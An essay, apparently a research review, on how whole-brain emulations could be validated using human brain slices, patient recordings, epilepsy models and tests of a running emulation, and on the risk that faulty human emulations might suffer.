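*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) shows that surgical tissue is good enough to scan. The sample came from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach a lesion in the hippocampus. The team cut it into 5,019 sections about 34 nanometres thick and imaged an area large enough to span all six layers of the cortex. The imaged volume contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

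The tissue went rapidly into fixative after surgery, and the team reports no recordings of its activity, so there is no data to score a model of it against. One excitatory neuron in the sample makes 53 synapses onto a single inhibitory cell, but only one onto most of its other targets. That connection should be very powerful, but its strength can only be guessed because nobody recorded from the two cells.

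A team could probably scan a recorded slice in the same way. The scanned sample is 0.17 millimetres thick, about half as thick as the slices Campagnola and colleagues used. The condition of the tissue is a bigger worry. Shapson-Coe and colleagues got images as good as those from well-preserved rodent brains, which they credit to rapid fixation. A recorded slice would go into fixative only after hours in a dish, with up to ten pipettes pushed into it. The Zurich experiments suggest that synapses can still be measured after such treatment, at least a few at a time.

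The software also missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and it labelled about one synapse in seven as the wrong type. A model built from the uncorrected output would lack about a third of its inhibitory synapses, which could easily cause seizure-like activity. The 104 neurons that people proofread needed an average of 761 corrections each. At that rate, ten recorded neurons would need about 7,600 corrections, which is manageable, but all the neurons in the sample, which make up roughly a third of its cells, would need more than 14 million.

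The fragment could still be useful before anyone scans a recorded slice. It comes from the middle temporal gyrus, where Planert and colleagues made their recordings. If researchers proofread enough of it, they could check whether about 16% of nearby pyramidal cells connect and whether loops are as rare as the recordings suggest. Agreement would be evidence that the tracing is accurate, but not evidence about activity.

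### A model built from rat measurements

The Blue Brain Project gives some idea of what researchers can model using data from brain slices. Henry Markram's team at EPFL, a Swiss university, started the project in 2005 and published its first major result, a simulated piece of rat cortex, in 2015. Scientific American reported that the model had some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team built it from measurements that experimenters can make in slices, such as the shapes and electrical properties of neurons and the ion channels in each type.

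*Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes the model as representing a two-week-old rat, with neurons of 55 shapes. The wiring came from an algorithm rather than a scan, so no neuron in the model corresponds to a particular neuron in a real rat.

Even so, the simulation reproduced experiments in slices and in living animals without having its parameters tuned, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Building a Digital Piece of Brain*. EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) also reports that the model's electrical behaviour matched a number of experiments. This suggests that data from small pieces of tissue can predict how a larger piece behaves. But the model was tested only against the typical behaviour of rat cortex, so these tests can't show whether a scan would predict the activity of one particular piece.

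*Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* uses a later version of the model with 211,712 neurons, which still lacked most of their synapses because those come from regions outside the model. To compensate, the modellers injected random input into every cell, using a method they credit to Isbister and colleagues. They set the input's strength to make the network fire at lifelike rates and respond realistically to a brief touch of a whisker, so these results weren't predictions of the model.

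*Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* compares the updated model's wiring with the MICrONS scan of mouse cortex. The model reproduced some patterns that are far more common in real cortex than in random networks. But it did not reproduce the tendency of one class of interneuron to place its synapses close to the target neuron's cell body, where they have more influence on whether that neuron fires. An emulation built from a scan should avoid this mistake, since a scan shows where every synapse is.

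Critics mostly doubted that so much detail was worthwhile. Scientific American reported that other neuroscientists expected the project to reveal no more than simpler simulations would. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) praised the effort of simulating "a tiny part of a tiny brain" but considered the question unsettled. Popular Science's *This Simulated Rat Brain Is Amazing, But Won't Solve Brain's Mysteries* mentions a letter from hundreds of scientists, but that letter criticised the management and scientific basis of the Human Brain Project, the larger European programme that Blue Brain belonged to.

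The comparison with simpler models matters most for validation. If a model with far less detail reproduces the same experimental results, matching those results doesn't show that the extra detail is correct, so builders would need tests that the simpler model fails.

### Three hundred tests for each type of cell

Suppose a model passes every test on human slices. The builders still need to know how often it might fail on cells they haven't tested. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

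(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 30 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The builders need 300 such tests to show that the rate is below 1%.

Researchers also need to test models on each type of cell, because a model can be right about one type and wrong about another. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues counted the types in 2023 by measuring which genes were active in over three million cells. The samples came from about 100 places in the brain, mostly from three donors who had died. The Allen Institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types* lists 3,313 types within 461 broader clusters. At 300 tests per type, roughly 3,000 types would require 900,000 tests.

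Planert and colleagues got about 53 good neurons from each patient. At that rate, 900,000 neurons would take about 17,000 patients. Even at the Berlin group's best rate of 99 neurons per patient, it would take about 9,000 patients.

Recordings are spread unevenly across the types, although those estimates assume an even spread. Planert and colleagues sorted 901 cells into four electrical types, with 445 cells in the most common type and only 27 in the rarest. If a model passed on all 27, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. Those 27 cells came from 22 patients, so at that rate collecting 300 would take about 240 patients.

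Connections need even more tests. An earlier Allen Institute study found 69 types of neuron in one strip of cortex, the middle temporal gyrus, which makes 4,761 combinations of sending and receiving cell. Testing 300 connections of each kind would mean recording about 1.4 million. At the Berlin rate of 62 connections per patient, that would take tissue from about 23,000 patients.

The number of types is uncertain. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* notes that counts of some types have doubled or tripled from one study to the next. Many of these types may behave alike electrically. For instance, the four electrical types in Berlin didn't match the genetic types in any simple way. If one rule for turning a scan into a working cell covers a group of related types, builders can pool the tests for those types.

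| Grouping in the atlas | Groups | Tests at 300 per group | Patients at 53 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superclusters | 31 | 9,300 | About 175 |
| Clusters | 461 | 138,300 | About 2,600 |
| Subclusters | 3,313 | 993,900 | About 18,800 |

The table slightly overstates the work, because some of the groups are not neurons. But pooling the types in a group is only safe if they follow the same rule, and researchers would have to test that too.

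Large errors are much easier to find. If the builders used the wrong rule for how a type's ion channels open, most cells of that type would probably fail. Five tests are enough to expose a fault that affects half of the cells, since the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For 3,000 types, that means 15,000 recordings from about 280 patients. This is 12 times as many patients as Planert and colleagues had, but a large group of hospitals could plausibly manage it.

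All of these figures are calculated as if cells were independent, but cells from one patient are not, because they share an age, a disease, a set of drugs and an operation. If the model works for some people and fails for others, the relevant sample size is the number of patients. Success in all of 23 patients would still be consistent with failure in about 13% of people.

These numbers are probably the best statistical argument for running a complete animal emulation. A working mouse emulation would test all of its cell types together, without needing 300 recordings from each type, though it would expose only the errors that change the mouse's activity or behaviour. Nobody knows what failure rate a human brain emulation could tolerate. At one per cent, 860 million of its neurons would be faulty.

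### What a slice leaves out

A slice loses almost all of its input from the rest of the brain. This matters less for a component check, because the scan shows where the blade cut each fibre, so modellers can cut the model in the same places and test whether it behaves like the slice. A match is evidence that the local circuit is right, but it doesn't test the fibres that run for centimetres between regions. The Blue Brain modellers found that their simulated cells needed a substitute for that long-range input to behave as cells do in a living animal.

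The fluid in the dish also lacks most of the neuromodulators that reach the cortex in a living person. Experimenters can add these chemicals one at a time. Peng and Mittermaier cite work on how noradrenaline and acetylcholine affect human basket cells, a kind of interneuron. Adding them this way would make the test harder to pass, but it wouldn't reproduce the changing mixtures in a living brain. A slice might also hide the kind of signalling that made predictions about the worm inaccurate, because neuropeptides released by the slice's cells could drift away into the fluid.

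Slices come from patients, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues doubt that surgery will ever supply fresh samples from healthy people. To check for effects of disease, researchers can compare tissue from epilepsy patients and tumour patients, since their illnesses should affect it differently. Planert and colleagues found that age, years of epilepsy and frequency of seizures had little influence on the cells' properties. Even abnormal tissue can be used to test whether a scan predicts how a slice behaves, as long as the recordings and the scan come from the same slice. The rules for making those predictions might still need adjusting for a healthy brain, especially if disease or drugs change something that isn't visible under the microscope.

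The shortage of regions is harder to get around. Most of the tissue is cortex that surgeons remove to reach a lesion. Researchers have also recorded from human hippocampus, and Peng and Mittermaier report that only about 1% of tested pairs there were connected, far fewer than in the cortex. But Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brain stem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Surgeons can't remove spare pieces of either, since these regions keep a person breathing and regulate sleep, hunger and temperature. Builders could test their rules on slices of monkey or mouse brain stem instead. This would still count as the direct route, but it would bring back the problem of differences between species.

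Slices kept in culture on a nutrient medium can live for weeks, which partly solves the problem of short survival. Peng and Mittermaier cite several studies of cultured human tissue, including one in which human cerebrospinal fluid helped the slices survive and kept their networks active. In those weeks, researchers could also add genes that make neurons glow when they fire, so that a microscope could follow hundreds of cells instead of ten. This would make large numbers of tests more feasible, although such recordings are slower and less precise than a pipette's. Cultured tissue may rewire itself after the cut. The comparison would still be fair, because a scan at the end would capture the new wiring, but rules learned from cultured cells might not apply to cells in an intact brain.

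Slices can also be used to test models of learning. Campagnola and colleagues measured changes in synaptic strength that lasted from milliseconds to seconds, and other researchers have studied longer-lasting changes in human slices. Modellers could try to predict these changes from the scan and a proposed learning rule. A successful prediction would support the rule for those synapses, but it wouldn't show that an emulation had kept the donor's memories or could form new ones. A slice has no body and produces no behaviour, so even a perfect model of one wouldn't establish whether an emulated person could recognise a friend or follow a conversation.

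## Checking models against living people and the running emulation

Experiments on brain slices can't test the long fibres between brain regions, the changing chemistry of a living brain, or behaviour. A team that skipped animal emulations would have to test those in people. Some of the evidence could come from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and some from devices that stand in for a small part of the hippocampus. The team could gather the rest only once the emulation was running.

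### Recording single neurons in patients

Only electrodes inside the brain can record the spikes of individual neurons in a living person. Most of the people studied are having surgery for conditions such as epilepsy or a tumour, or are paralysed and have joined trials of brain–computer interfaces. The table compares the main devices, using The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language* and the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

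| Device | Where it records | Neurons at once | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwires | Deep structures such as the hippocampus | Usually a few | Hours |
| Utah array | A small patch of cortex | Often well below 150 | Years in some people |
| Neuropixels probe | A line through the cortex, or deeper | Dozens, and over 200 at best | Minutes, during surgery |
| Neuralink implant | Motor cortex | Unclear (1,024 electrodes) | Months or longer |

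Microwires often pick up very little. *Microelectrode Implantation in Human Insula* reports signals from 12 separate neurons on 64 contacts in four patients. Electrical noise had spoiled the recordings from the first seven patients.

A Neuropixels probe is a silicon needle roughly 0.1 millimetres wide that can record from 384 sites at once. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2023) used these probes to record 685 neurons in eight patients who were awake during surgery. The recordings came from nine places in the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech, with 37 to 117 neurons per insertion. The patients listened to spoken sentences for about eight minutes, and 61% of the neurons responded. Some responded to nasal consonants such as m and n, others to changes in pitch or the start of a sentence.

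Builders could play an emulation the same sentences that people heard while their neurons were recorded, then check whether neurons in the same brain area respond to the same groups of sounds. A mouse emulation couldn't provide this test, because mice don't understand speech. A match would only show that the area works as it does in a typical person, since the recordings come from people other than the one emulated.

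Recordings from the donor would be a much stronger check. The Transmitter describes neurons tuned to a single concept. One might respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston whether the patient sees her photo, hears her name or just thinks of her. If researchers found such a cell in a donor, and the scan showed which cell the electrode had been next to, that cell's counterpart in the emulation should also respond to her. An emulation that had lost the donor's memories would be unlikely to pass this test by luck.

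The first Neuropixels probes used in people were a centimetre long, too short to reach deep structures unless surgeons first removed the cortex above. In *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026) used a longer version in nine patients and reached the hippocampus through intact cortex. They allowed no more than 30 minutes for research in each operation, and the recordings lasted 5 to about 21 minutes. Seven of the patients were under general anaesthetic. The brain also moves against the probe with every heartbeat and breath, although working through a small hole in the skull reduced the movement.

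*A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings in the UK from six patients who were having shunts fitted to drain fluid from the brain. The yield rose to 146 neurons as the team improved the method. Adding these patients to those with epilepsy and tumours should help researchers separate the effects of a disease from normal activity.

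Even a recording of 200 neurons captures only one in 430 million of the human brain's 86 billion, whereas researchers have recorded about one in 70 of a mouse's. Recordings from patients can therefore check a model at a few points but can't show whether most of it is right.

Researchers also can't switch on a chosen neuron in a living person, as they can in a worm or a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the available methods, such as deep brain stimulation, affect large populations of cells. This makes degeneracy harder to deal with, because responses to stimulation can distinguish models that look the same at rest. Coarse stimulation is still useful, though. In three of their patients, Brown and colleagues stimulated one side of the brain while recording from the other. Predicting how the recorded neurons respond would be a harder test for a model than matching their activity at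 rest.

A team may also be able to get wiring and activity from the same piece of human brain. Leonard and colleagues put their probes into tissue that surgeons were about to remove, and later examined some of it under a microscope to find the layers of the cortex. A team could instead scan the removed tissue with an electron microscope and compare its wiring with the activity recorded while the person was awake. This proposal is a reconstruction, and the hardest part would probably be matching the recorded spikes to cells in the scan, because a probe locates neurons only approximately.

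### Models of individual epilepsy patients

Doctors have begun to test computer models of individual people's brains, though these are far coarser than an emulation. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, around 40% of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy still have seizures after surgery, partly because implanted electrodes cover so little of the brain that they can miss where the seizures begin.

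Huifang Wang, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help find where a patient's seizures start. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how it works. The software uses one MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and another to estimate the connections between them. Each region gets a set of equations that can switch between normal and seizure activity. The software then adjusts how prone each region is to seizures until the model fits recordings of the patient's seizures.

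Wang's team tested the method on 53 past patients. About six in ten of the regions it picked were also on the clinicians' list (a precision of 0.6). This result is hard to interpret because the clinicians can be wrong too, and they used the same kind of recordings to help draw up their list.

Surgical results are a better check, and 25 of the patients had operations. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that when seizures continued, an average of 41% of the regions the model had picked were outside the tissue that surgeons removed. The share was smaller in patients whose seizures stopped. We'd expect this if the model had found regions that the surgeons missed. But the model would probably pick more regions in patients whose seizures start in many places, and those patients would also be harder to cure, so the same pattern could appear even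 if the model often picked the wrong regions.

Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (*Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, 2025) tried to get around the lack of ground truth by simulating 30 patients using data from 30 real ones. Researchers know where seizures start in a simulated patient, so they can score any method for finding the source. But if the simulation and the method share a mistaken assumption about how seizures spread, the method will still score well.

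EPINOV, a randomised trial with 356 participants at 11 French centres, is the first large test of whether the model helps patients. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using Virtual Epileptic Patient software* lists one group in which doctors can use the model's results to plan surgery and one in which they can't. Doctors and patients know who is in which group. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to finish by late 2026, with analysis to follow. The team doesn't appear to have published the outcome yet.

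A good result would be encouraging for brain emulation, because it would suggest that a model fitted to one person can help predict how that person will respond to an intervention. But the trial measures whether the model helps surgeons, and a model can be useful without being very accurate. The trial's model also has no neurons or synapses, so even complete success wouldn't validate one that has them.

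EBRAINS also reports that the commercial version of the software will need further clinical testing before hospitals can use it. An emulation should likewise be retested after any change to its program or parameters, since the change could invalidate earlier results.

### Replacing part of the hippocampus

Another way to test a model is to let it do the job of the part it represents. Ted Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues have worked towards this in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Signals there pass from area CA3 to area CA1. The team's model takes spikes recorded in CA3 and predicts which CA1 neurons should fire and when. Small electrical pulses based on that prediction then stimulate CA1.

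*Memory Prosthesis* lists the parts of the model. In simplified form, each CA1 neuron has a hidden voltage

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + n(t)

and fires when w reaches a threshold. Here u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own spikes, and n is random noise. The researchers fit u and a to recordings and don't use a map of the synapses. The model is therefore a simulation of the connection between CA3 and CA1, and its success doesn't test the mapping from structure to function.

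The clearest replacement test was in rats that had learned a short-term memory task. The team chemically damaged the connection between the two areas. With the device, the rats succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 50% without it.

The researchers then worked with monkeys. *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits* describes sending 20-microamp, one-millisecond pulses to CA1 while the monkeys were taking in what they had to remember. The team had already found that this stimulation improved the monkeys' performance. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* reports that the same type of model worked in rodents, monkeys and finally humans.

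*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in eight patients with epilepsy. The researchers checked the predictions against recordings they hadn't used to fit the model. Stimulation based on the model also worked significantly better than random pulses of the same strength and frequency, so the benefit didn't come only from exciting the hippocampus.

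The effects on memory are mixed. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* describes a related device that used a fixed pattern of pulses for each category of image. The researchers worked out the patterns from each patient's own neurons. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of patient and image-category combinations. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, so memory got better in roughly 15% of combinations and worse in about 8%.

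The human tests are also less direct than the one in rats. The rats had lost the connection that the device replaced, while in the patients the pulses added to the activity of their own hippocampus. A poor model might still help by strengthening weak memories, though the comparison with random pulses makes this less likely.

For brain emulation, a more relevant experiment would start with hippocampal tissue that surgeons had to remove anyway. Researchers would scan it, build a model from the scan, and connect the model to the patient's remaining brain. If the patient's memory recovered, that would be evidence that a scan can capture what a piece of human brain does. No one seems to have proposed a trial like this. Current electrodes also reach far too few cells to carry all the signals that normally enter and leave the hippocampus.

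Berger's team tested its model in rats and monkeys without emulating either animal, and a project that goes straight to a human emulation could test its components the same way.

### Donor brains on life support

A whole human brain that stayed active outside the body would be an ideal test object. Researchers could implant many more electrodes than any patient would accept, then scan the brain. Machines can already keep some of the brain's biological processes going after death, but they don't restore its normal activity.

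The method began with pigs. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* describes how Nenad Sestan's team at Yale pumped a blood substitute for six hours through the brains of pigs slaughtered four hours earlier. The system, called BrainEx, restored circulation, metabolism and some spontaneous activity at synapses. But NIH, the US medical research agency, reports that the brains showed none of the brain-wide electrical activity that would indicate awareness.

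The company Bexorg now uses this approach to test drugs in donated human brains. *Brain Perfusion Drug Testing*, a blog post, reports that Bexorg uses the anaesthetic propofol to suppress electrical activity throughout the tissue. The company does this for a practical reason, that spontaneous firing would use up energy and destroy the tissue, and an ethical one, that the brain can't become conscious without organised activity. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Neither alive nor dead disembodied human brains put to use in medicine*, the brains are especially suitable for studying neurodegenerative diseases, partly because that research generally doesn't depend on electrical activity.

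Researchers need neural activity to test an emulation, so they can't use a perfused brain with its activity suppressed to check whether a model predicts the right spikes. If they let the brain fire normally, they would have to ask whether the donor's brain was suffering, which is the same problem an emulation raises.

Perfused brains might still help with component checks. Surgeons can't supply healthy slices of brain stem or hypothalamus, but a donor's brain includes both regions. If cells from these regions could fire again once technicians washed out the propofol, researchers could test them in a dish without reviving the whole brain. This is speculative, because tissue that has gone hours without blood may no longer behave normally.

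### Questioning the finished emulation

Once an emulation is running, its builders can record every neuron in it, which nobody can do in a living brain. They can ask it questions, look for seizures, compare its sleep with human sleep, and calculate what an electrode or an MRI scanner would have picked up.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) suggests that the original person could question the copy about things only the original would know. A destructive scan makes that impossible, so the donor would have to leave sealed questions and answers beforehand. The builders must not see the answers or use them to tune the model.

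Some of these tests could be very precise. Suppose the donor memorises a random ten-digit number and tells no one. An emulation that guessed would have a one in ten billion chance of getting it right. A correct answer would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that this memory had survived, though it wouldn't show how many others had.

To test the emulation's memory, the donor could leave answers to 200 questions about ordinary events in their life. People forget things anyway, so the donor should retake the test a few months later as a baseline. If they got 90% right on the second attempt, chance alone would typically move the emulation's score by about two percentage points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.02. A score of 80% would be a clear sign of damage, as long as the time between learning and testing was similar for the donor and the emulation.

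The donor's relatives should take the test too, and so should a language model trained on the donor's messages and diary. If they also scored 80%, the answers would be too easy to guess. The most useful questions are about things the donor never wrote down or told anyone.

Skills and personality are harder to score. An emulation of a pianist might play badly because its memories are damaged or because its simulated fingers don't move like the donor's. Personality questionnaires are easy to repeat, but many people get similar results, so a match is weak evidence that the emulation resembles this donor in particular. Friends might notice subtler changes, but their desire to believe that the person has come back might bias their judgment.

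None of these tests can establish whether the emulation has experiences. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would by definition keep expressing that enthusiasm. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the donor.

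### When self-report fails

One of the main attractions of emulating a human without emulating animals first is that a human emulation could describe its own faults, but a damaged emulation may be unable to do so. There seems to be little published work on this problem, so this argument draws on what happens to people with brain damage.

A fault in the areas that produce speech, or in the link to the simulated body, could leave an emulation silent but in pain. Its builders might take the silence to mean that it was not conscious. Other faults could make it talk fluently but say things that are false. After some strokes, people insist that a paralysed arm is fine. People with certain kinds of amnesia fill the gaps with invented memories and believe them. An emulation with similar damage could pass a casual interview, although sealed questions about the donor's life should expose the invented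 memories.

An emulation that couldn't form new memories would be especially hard to assess. It might be terrified for an hour, forget the hour, and then tell an interviewer that it felt well. This fault is realistic because the most complete models of the fly brain don't include learning.

Repairs could also make the reports less reliable. If builders keep adjusting a model until it stops complaining, they may have fixed the cause of the complaints or just damaged its ability to complain. To tell which, they would need some sign of distress that they hadn't been trying to remove.

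Activity inside the emulation could provide a check on what it reports. A seizure should be obvious from the way neurons fire together, whatever the emulation says. Pain is harder to detect because there is no agreed pattern of neural activity that reliably shows how much someone is suffering. Recordings from patients who can describe their pain might help, but only if the same activity corresponds to the same experience in the emulation, which is part of what the builders are trying to find out.

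Reports also come too late to prevent the first harm, since the emulation may already be sentient when the questions begin. At 20 seconds each, 200 questions would mean more than an hour of experience for the emulation. Checking whether it can form lasting memories would probably take at least a day, and some faults, such as synapses that slowly drift out of balance, might not appear for months.

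## Whether skipping animals makes suffering human emulations more likely

Builders can discover many of an emulation's faults only by running it, and by then it may already be in pain. This is probably the most serious objection to the direct route. Its parts come from several writers, but the full argument here is a reconstruction:

1. The first attempts to emulate a brain will mostly fail.
2. Some of the failures will run, feel something and suffer.
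3. Working animal emulations would reduce the number of human failures.
4. A human failure is bad enough to outweigh the animal failures it takes to prevent it.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that skipping animals makes suffering human emulations more likely. Premise 4 matters for whether skipping animals is worse overall, since emulated animals might suffer too.

### Failures that still run

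Most people would agree that early attempts will fail. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still have no accepted emulation of it. It's less clear how a faulty human emulation would behave. It might stay silent or fall into something like a coma, since even a small injury to the upper brain stem can leave a person unconscious. Or it might wake up with some functions damaged.

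In the lobster simulations, Prinz and her colleagues found almost eight circuits that fired in the right order but with abnormal timing for every one with a normal rhythm. A good scan would rule out many of the synapse strengths they tried, so the ratio in a human brain is unlikely to be the same. But partly working emulations could still easily outnumber normal ones.

### If emulations can't feel anything

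If no emulation can be conscious, failed emulations will not suffer. John Searle's arguments suggest that none can be, and some other philosophers think that consciousness depends on living tissue. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a blog post that answers a philosophical critique of emulation, discusses the possibility that two creatures could behave identically even if only one were conscious.

Doubt about whether emulations can feel doesn't change which route looks worse, because it lowers the expected number of suffering human and animal emulations by the same proportion. If there is only a 20% chance that emulations of any species can feel, both numbers fall by 80%.

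Some philosophers argue that emulations could be conscious, using a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems unlikely that their experience could fade or change drastically without their noticing. Even if this argument works, it applies only to a faithful copy. The parts of a flawed emulation don't do the same job as the originals, so its builders can't use the argument to work out what it feels, or whether it feels anything.

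Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepts that the moral status of animal emulations is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes his rule that people should treat an emulation as though it might have every mental capacity of the brain it copies. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives the example that someone who pinches the tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. The MercatorNet columnist sees such dilemmas as a reason to question the idea of animal rights. That may be a fair challenge to some theories of animal ethics, but it isn't evidence that emulations can't suffer.

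Builders can use Sandberg's rule to judge what an emulation might be capable of feeling, but not what it actually feels. A flawed copy of a calm, healthy donor's brain might be in agony. So builders who follow the rule still need to consider how the emulation differs from the original.

Sandberg also argues that if it's wrong to switch off a brain-damaged person, it's wrong to switch off an equivalent emulation. Builders of early human emulations might therefore end up with many brain-damaged "patients" that use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic hope of a cure. The human-sized simulation at Fudan University used about 14,000 graphics processors, so 20 patients of that size would need 280,000, and they would still run at least 65 times slower than real time. Live Science reports that it's uncertain whether researchers could store a damaged emulation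 while trying to make a better one.

Sandberg told Live Science that finding out whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation and asking it, though he expected researchers to emulate animals first. His point gives some support to eventually emulating humans, but a damaged emulation may not be able to answer reliably.

### Whether a badly damaged mind could suffer

A flawed emulation might be too disordered to suffer. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, gives the most detailed account of what suffering requires. He thinks that a system must meet at least four conditions:

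- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can have states with negative value, such as frustrated desires.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and can't distance itself from them by recognising them as representations.

Metzinger concludes that a conscious system without a coherent self-model can't suffer. But he also describes the unexpected break-up of a self-model as a typical sign of suffering in living things, because it indicates that the organism is losing control of itself. These claims are compatible if the worst suffering happens in a mind whose self-model is damaged but not gone. An emulation with moderate faults might then suffer more than one with severe faults, which might not suffer at all.

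Partial validation can therefore make suffering more likely. Tests on slices of human tissue could help a team fix enough errors to turn an emulation that would have felt nothing into one that can suffer. Starting with animals has the same problem, because a mouse emulation would help builders remove the most serious faults but leave subtler ones that are specific to human brains.

Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. New evidence could end the ban early or extend it. He argues that the number of artificial sufferers could become enormous, that the increase might be irreversible, and that nobody understands consciousness or suffering well enough to calculate the risk. In an older argument that Gizmodo quotes, he compares the first conscious machines to impaired infants who feel their own deficits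 and have no lobby to protect them.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply to Metzinger, says that his argument is unsound as it stands and that he makes a category error. The objection concerns conscious machines in general and would need a separate defence for a machine that copies the causal structure of a brain known to be conscious.

The ban would cover human emulations as well as emulations of any animal that might be conscious, so in principle it doesn't favour going straight to humans. In practice it would probably restrict mainly animal work, since forecasters expect small-animal emulations well before human ones. If the ban simply lapsed in 2050, somebody could attempt a human emulation with very little experience of animal ones.

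### Small faults that cause terrible suffering

Some genetic disorders suggest what a moderately faulty emulation might experience. In inherited erythromelalgia, a mutation makes a sodium channel called Nav1.7, which helps pain-sensing nerve cells fire, open too easily. It often opens at voltages only 5 to 15 millivolts lower than normal. Mild warmth can cause burning pain in the hands and feet, and some patients keep their feet in iced water for relief. People who inherit two broken copies of the same gene feel no pain.

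One of these mutations makes pain-sensing neurons fire more easily but makes neurons in the sympathetic nervous system, which helps control blood vessels, fire less easily. A team that checked its model of a channel in only one type of cell could therefore badly misjudge what the channel does in another.

The comparison with an emulation is imperfect because these pain-sensing cells lie outside the brain. If builders emulate only the brain, its pain signals will come from a simulated body, and the builders can turn those signals off. But pain can also start within the brain. Some people have constant burning pain after a stroke, and turning off the simulated nerves wouldn't prevent pain from a similar fault in an emulation.

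Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is closer to an error that builders might make. The patient's antibodies make neurons remove one type of glutamate receptor from their synapses, but the synapses remain. Within weeks, a previously healthy person may become paranoid, hallucinate, have seizures, stop speaking and lose control of their breathing. Most patients recover well with treatment, and they often remember little of the worst period. In an emulation, one wrong number for the current through this receptor could affect excitatory synapses throughout the brain. If the builders then corrected the number, the emulation might not remember how bad the faulty run had been.

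Delirium can occur without a specific fault. An infection, a new drug or an operation can cause it, especially in older people. Patients can't concentrate, their sleep is disrupted, and some become convinced that the nurses want to kill them. Many remember the fear afterwards. This is good evidence that a disordered mind can suffer, because patients who don't know where they are can still be terrified. A new emulation with an unfamiliar body, poor sensory input and badly simulated hormones seems to be at high risk of something similar.

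An emulation that doesn't communicate could also be suffering. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described pain and fear, and said she had wondered why she didn't eat, because nobody had told her about her feeding tube.

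All of these patients had brains that developed normally and were mostly intact. An emulation with one wrong parameter might be like them, but one with thousands of unrelated errors might not be like any patient. It could be unconscious, or suffer in ways no person has. The examples are also unusually dramatic. Many small changes to ion channels do little harm, partly because living neurons adjust their other channels to compensate. An emulation that leaves out gene expression might not be able to make these adjustments, so it could be more fragile than a person.

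A mouse emulation would reveal some of these faults but not others. If builders used the same wrong value for the NMDA receptor in both species, the mouse would probably have seizures or behave very strangely. An error in a rule that applies only to human channels wouldn't show up in the mouse. Delirium would be hard to recognise because a confused mouse might just look inactive.

### How an animal failure compares with a human one

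The case for emulating animals first is weaker if the animals suffer too. Birch sorts animals by the strength of the evidence that they are sentient. A system is a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An "investigation priority" does not meet this standard, but further research could change its status.

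Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects, including mice and flies, as sentience candidates. He classes nematode worms as investigation priorities. For vertebrates, he wants further research to concentrate on juvenile and larval stages, which would include zebrafish larvae, which are good subjects for recording. If emulations have the same status as the animals they copy, a faulty worm emulation is a much smaller worry than a faulty mouse emulation.

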